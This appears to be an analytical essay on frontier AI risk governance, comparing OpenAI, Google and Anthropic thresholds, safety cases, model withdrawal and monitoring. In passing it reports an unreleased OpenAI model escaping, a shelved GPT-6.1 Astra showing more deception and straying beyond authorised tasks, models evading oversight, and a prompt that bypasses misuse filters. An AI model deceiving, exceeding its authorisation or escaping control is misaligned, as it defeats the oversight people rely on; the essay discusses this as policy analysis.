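The six-month review in the OpenAI column comes from Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, which links it to EU rules.

Google's approach to retesting saves effort when a new version hardly differs from the old one, but many small improvements could add up unnoticed. If each of ten updates makes a model 10% better, the last version is 2.6 times as good as the original. Google avoids most of this problem by comparing each version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than with the version just before it.

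Reports on a fixed schedule, like those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), can catch increases in danger that happen without any change to the model, for example because somebody publishes better tools for it. But if the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it more than triples between two reports six months apart. Anthropic therefore also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, so slow testing still delays the analysis.

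OpenAI treats the best performance it can get from a model in a one-time test as a lower bound on what users will get from it. For manipulation, it relies mainly on evidence gathered after release. It has set no capability tiers for that risk and thinks that monitoring real use may work better than testing in advance. This may well be right, because influence campaigns depend on how real people react, but it means that the evidence would come from the first people manipulated. Google has set a critical level for manipulation, though it calls the level exploratory.

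Google's misuse rules require safeguards on a model's behaviour only for external deployment. An unreleased model that escaped on its own, as OpenAI's did, would have to fall under a separate level for "stealth and situational awareness". That level belongs to a lower tier of "tracked" levels, which Google introduced in April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2025). For that level, Google also reviews high-risk internal uses. Whether Google examined such a model closely before it escaped would depend on whether its testers had noticed that the model could evade oversight.

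Google's argument about rivals follows from the formula above: if a similar public model has weaker safeguards, withholding Google's own model prevents little harm. But every company can make this argument. Two developers might each be willing to hold back if the other did, yet both release because neither expects the other to wait.

Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem and has dropped its earlier promise to keep its own models' risks acceptable whatever others do. If it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It could hardly claim such a lead now. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. When Anthropic's argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that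 others already impose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. This is a real check, but it involves nobody from other companies or from a government.

### A shelved model, a biology threshold and an acne prescription

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI therefore stopped the release because of how the model behaved, not because it crossed a capability threshold, and a company whose rules covered only capabilities might have released it.

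OpenAI seems to have lost little by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and again matched the best models on Epoch's index, though it says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. With a delay of weeks rather than years, C is small, and even a modest chance of serious harm would justify the decision. The decision kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, but a shelved model can still cause harm if the company's own staff use it.

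The second decision had the opposite outcome. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic already treats the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 as having crossed it. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred world-leading specialists.

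Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a step change in advance. A test can correctly show that today's model is below the threshold without indicating that the next one will be far above it. Lead time calculated from a smooth curve would then be worthless. Testing partly trained versions of a model would help, because testers could notice a jump before training ended. A developer could also prepare the safeguards for the higher level while its models are still at the lower one.

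That preparation may be less demanding than it sounds, because crossing the higher threshold would change Anthropic's own plans only moderately. Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to give policymakers its analysis of the most worrying threats. It recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the model or bypass its safeguards, but it doesn't commit to meeting that standard alone.

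Utah has approved a plan that relaxes oversight of a prescribing AI as evidence comes in. Since 5 October, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

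Unlike most AI monitoring, the pilot has a complete count of uses, so a reviewer can calculate an error rate. But if the physician finds no serious errors among the 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). After 500 cases without a serious error, it could still be as high as 0.6%. Those limits may be acceptable for a skin cream, but they would not be for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

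Deterioration is also slow to detect in the last stage. If the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions contain a serious error, each week's sample has only an 18% chance of including one, and the physician would need five or six weeks on average to see the first. A plan that loosens supervision in stages should therefore also include conditions for tightening it again, such as two serious errors in a month or a new version of the model.

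### Updating a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses "safety case" to mean a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because an argument that a model is safe as a chatbot doesn't cover the same model when it can operate a power station. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to write safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

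A good safety case links each claim to its evidence, so people can work out what a new finding changes. For example, the developer of a hosted model that could help with cyberattacks might argue that release is safe because filters block 99% of misuse attempts and monitors catch 90% of the rest before any harm occurs. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a month, 10 get past the filters and one of those also gets past the monitors.

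Three weeks after release, somebody publishes a prompt that gets past the filters every time. All 1,000 attempts now reach the monitors, and 100 succeed. The model hasn't changed, but the harm has risen a hundredfold. It could rise further if the staff who investigate the monitors' alerts can't handle a hundred times as many.

A developer can decide in advance what it will do about this. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning may no longer hold. In the example, one such condition could be that someone finds a prompt that generally gets past the filters. The developer would then restrict security work to verified customers the same day. Before reopening access, it would repair the filters, test them with new attacks and revise the safety case. Google also allows monitoring and incidents to change a safety case,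 and sends material changes back to the people who approve releases.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation earlier, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Hugging Face breach is a good argument for this, because no review before public release could have prevented it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of ability brings new complexity. AI developers may have to make arguments about abilities that nobody has thought to test for, whereas aircraft engineers mostly deal with known ways for a wing to fail.

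### When withdrawal works

The developer in this example could restrict access because the model ran on its own servers. It could also have closed accounts, gone back to an older version or switched the model off. None of this works for an open-weight model, and people can also remove any safeguards the developer trained into it. If a developer has shared the weights with only a small group, authorities might still stop them spreading, but Barnett points out that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

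The same alarm can therefore justify different decisions. Suppose a test gives a 15% chance that a model is dangerous, and delaying release to find out for certain would cost $5 million. If the model is dangerous, it will do $10 million of harm for every month that it is available. The developer of a hosted model expects to notice and withdraw it within a month, so a delay would prevent only $10 million of harm and is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 50%. If the developer publishes the weights and people use them for three years, a delay would prevent $360 million of harm, and the threshold falls to 1.4%. At a 15% chance of danger, the developer should offer the hosted version and delay publishing the weights.

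In a staged release, several months of hosted use would give the developer evidence about misuse before it decided whether to release the weights, which can't be recalled. The evidence would be incomplete because some criminals wait for a version that nobody can monitor. A safety case for open weights also has to allow for years of better tools and further training by other people.

Being able to withdraw a model doesn't protect against some harms. If a model can help someone release a new virus, a single release in the first week may cause severe harm before the model is withdrawn. Withdrawal also becomes harder as people come to rely on a model. If a hospital has built its triage system on one, losing it overnight would put patients at risk, so officials may hesitate to order a withdrawal even when it is technically easy. Customers can reduce this problem by keeping an older model ready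 as a replacement.

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and a developer that refuses can face a fine. This power is strong for hosted models, but for open-weight models it can do little more than stop the developer from distributing further copies.

### Do companies just move the thresholds?

Critics have good reason to be suspicious. OpenAI once said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But the post concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify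 how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

Anthropic published five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the first of these broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. He describes flexibility as the policy's basic design principle. GovAI replies that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, but its final verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

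Both can be right. A promise that a company would break under pressure falsely reassures outsiders, and dropping it corrects that impression. But people who took jobs or supported the company because of the promise can't undo those decisions, and they have less reason to believe the company's next promise.

Some changes to thresholds and policies are justified. In the hospital example, the government should lower the alert level from 9.5 hours to 4 when the doubling time shortens and the data get older. Changes can also add oversight, as when Anthropic amended its policy in April to let its trust request outside reviews of risk reports. A threshold that rises just as a model approaches it is more suspicious, but Google's rules allow this. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable, the response may include changing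 the alert threshold. That is sensible if the alert was badly calibrated, but Google makes this judgement about a model it wants to release.

Precise wording leaves less room for such judgements, but still leaves some. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether AI progress has doubled in speed. Anthropic defines this as two years' normal progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold each year, doubling means 81-fold growth in a year. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would have expected without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it had sustained without much AI help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling. METR's reviewers mostly estimated a speed-up of about twofold at Anthropic in October, which is right at the threshold, so the choice of baseline could determine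 whether the test is met.

A few rules would make it harder for a company to change a threshold for its own convenience. The company could apply a new threshold only to models it has not yet started to test. It could publish the result under both the old and new thresholds. Anthropic already has its board approve changes in consultation with the trust, and publishes a list of them. An outside body with the power to reject changes would be a stronger safeguard. A threshold written into law would be stronger still, although legislators can change thresholds too and usually take longer to correct a bad one.

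### Does monitoring replace action?

A second objection is that monitoring gives companies and governments something to do instead of acting. Each worrying result leads to another test while the models continue to improve. Barnett gives the best reason to take this seriously. He thinks the ways governments could lose control of AI have no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could set off runaway progress in AI research. Governments might recognise the limit only after passing it. He therefore recommends acting early, while restraint is still possible, rather than waiting for clearer signals.

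Barnett still supports monitoring. He wants governments to track chips, develop ways to check what the chips are doing, and follow progress in AI capabilities through compulsory reporting, outside audits and perhaps resident inspectors like those at American nuclear power plants. He also wants them to keep chip production concentrated in a few places and start talks with rival powers. These measures would keep a halt to AI development possible without imposing one, and he considers the burden they would create today relatively small.

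The formula for acting on an alarm supports part of his case. If a loss is very large and irreversible, C / L becomes so small that even a 0.1% chance of danger justifies a modest precaution, and no test is accurate enough to rule out a chance that small. The same reasoning could justify stopping almost anything if someone assumes a large enough loss, so the estimates of C and L need as much scrutiny as the test results. The argument works best for measures like Barnett's, which impose little burden and lose their value if they come too late. It is weaker as a reason to ban a particular model that has passed every test.

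Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. "Testing must then inform decisions about what may proceed", it says, along with the necessary safeguards and limits. Legislators would give officials the authority in advance to take a series of measures. Officials could begin by demanding more information, tests, safeguards or monitoring, or by setting conditions on deployment. If necessary, they could then restrict access to computing power or put a capability under stronger public control.

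Setting this up beforehand would save lead time. In the hospital example, a government that first had to pass a new law would probably have used up its eight months before the hospitals started work. A range of measures also makes it easier to act on a 15% chance, because an official who can only ban or allow a model will usually allow it.

Microsoft develops models and rents out computing power, so the rules it proposes would bind its competitors and might suit a large company better than a small one. It also wants governments to build on the industry's existing standards. Still, its proposal goes well beyond the voluntary access that American and British testers now depend on, and would leave final decisions to governments.

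Microsoft's proposal also partly covers unreleased models, through limits on autonomous AI research that would tighten as systems became more capable and worked with less human direction. Barnett would intervene earlier still, by keeping the option to prohibit the largest training runs. They disagree largely about whether tests can identify a dangerous model in time. If they can, Microsoft's approach allows many more useful models. But if abilities can jump from one model to the next, as Mowshowitz fears, a government that waits for test results may learn that a model is dangerous only after it has been built.

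Under either approach, officials can still delay by asking for more evidence. A law could limit this with a longer version of OpenAI's 30-minute rule. If a model set off an alarm, the responsible official would have, say, 30 days to dismiss it and publish the reasons, or the precaution would start automatically. The deadline would have to fit within the lead time. The hospitals have only a month to spare, so a single 30-day delay would use all of it.
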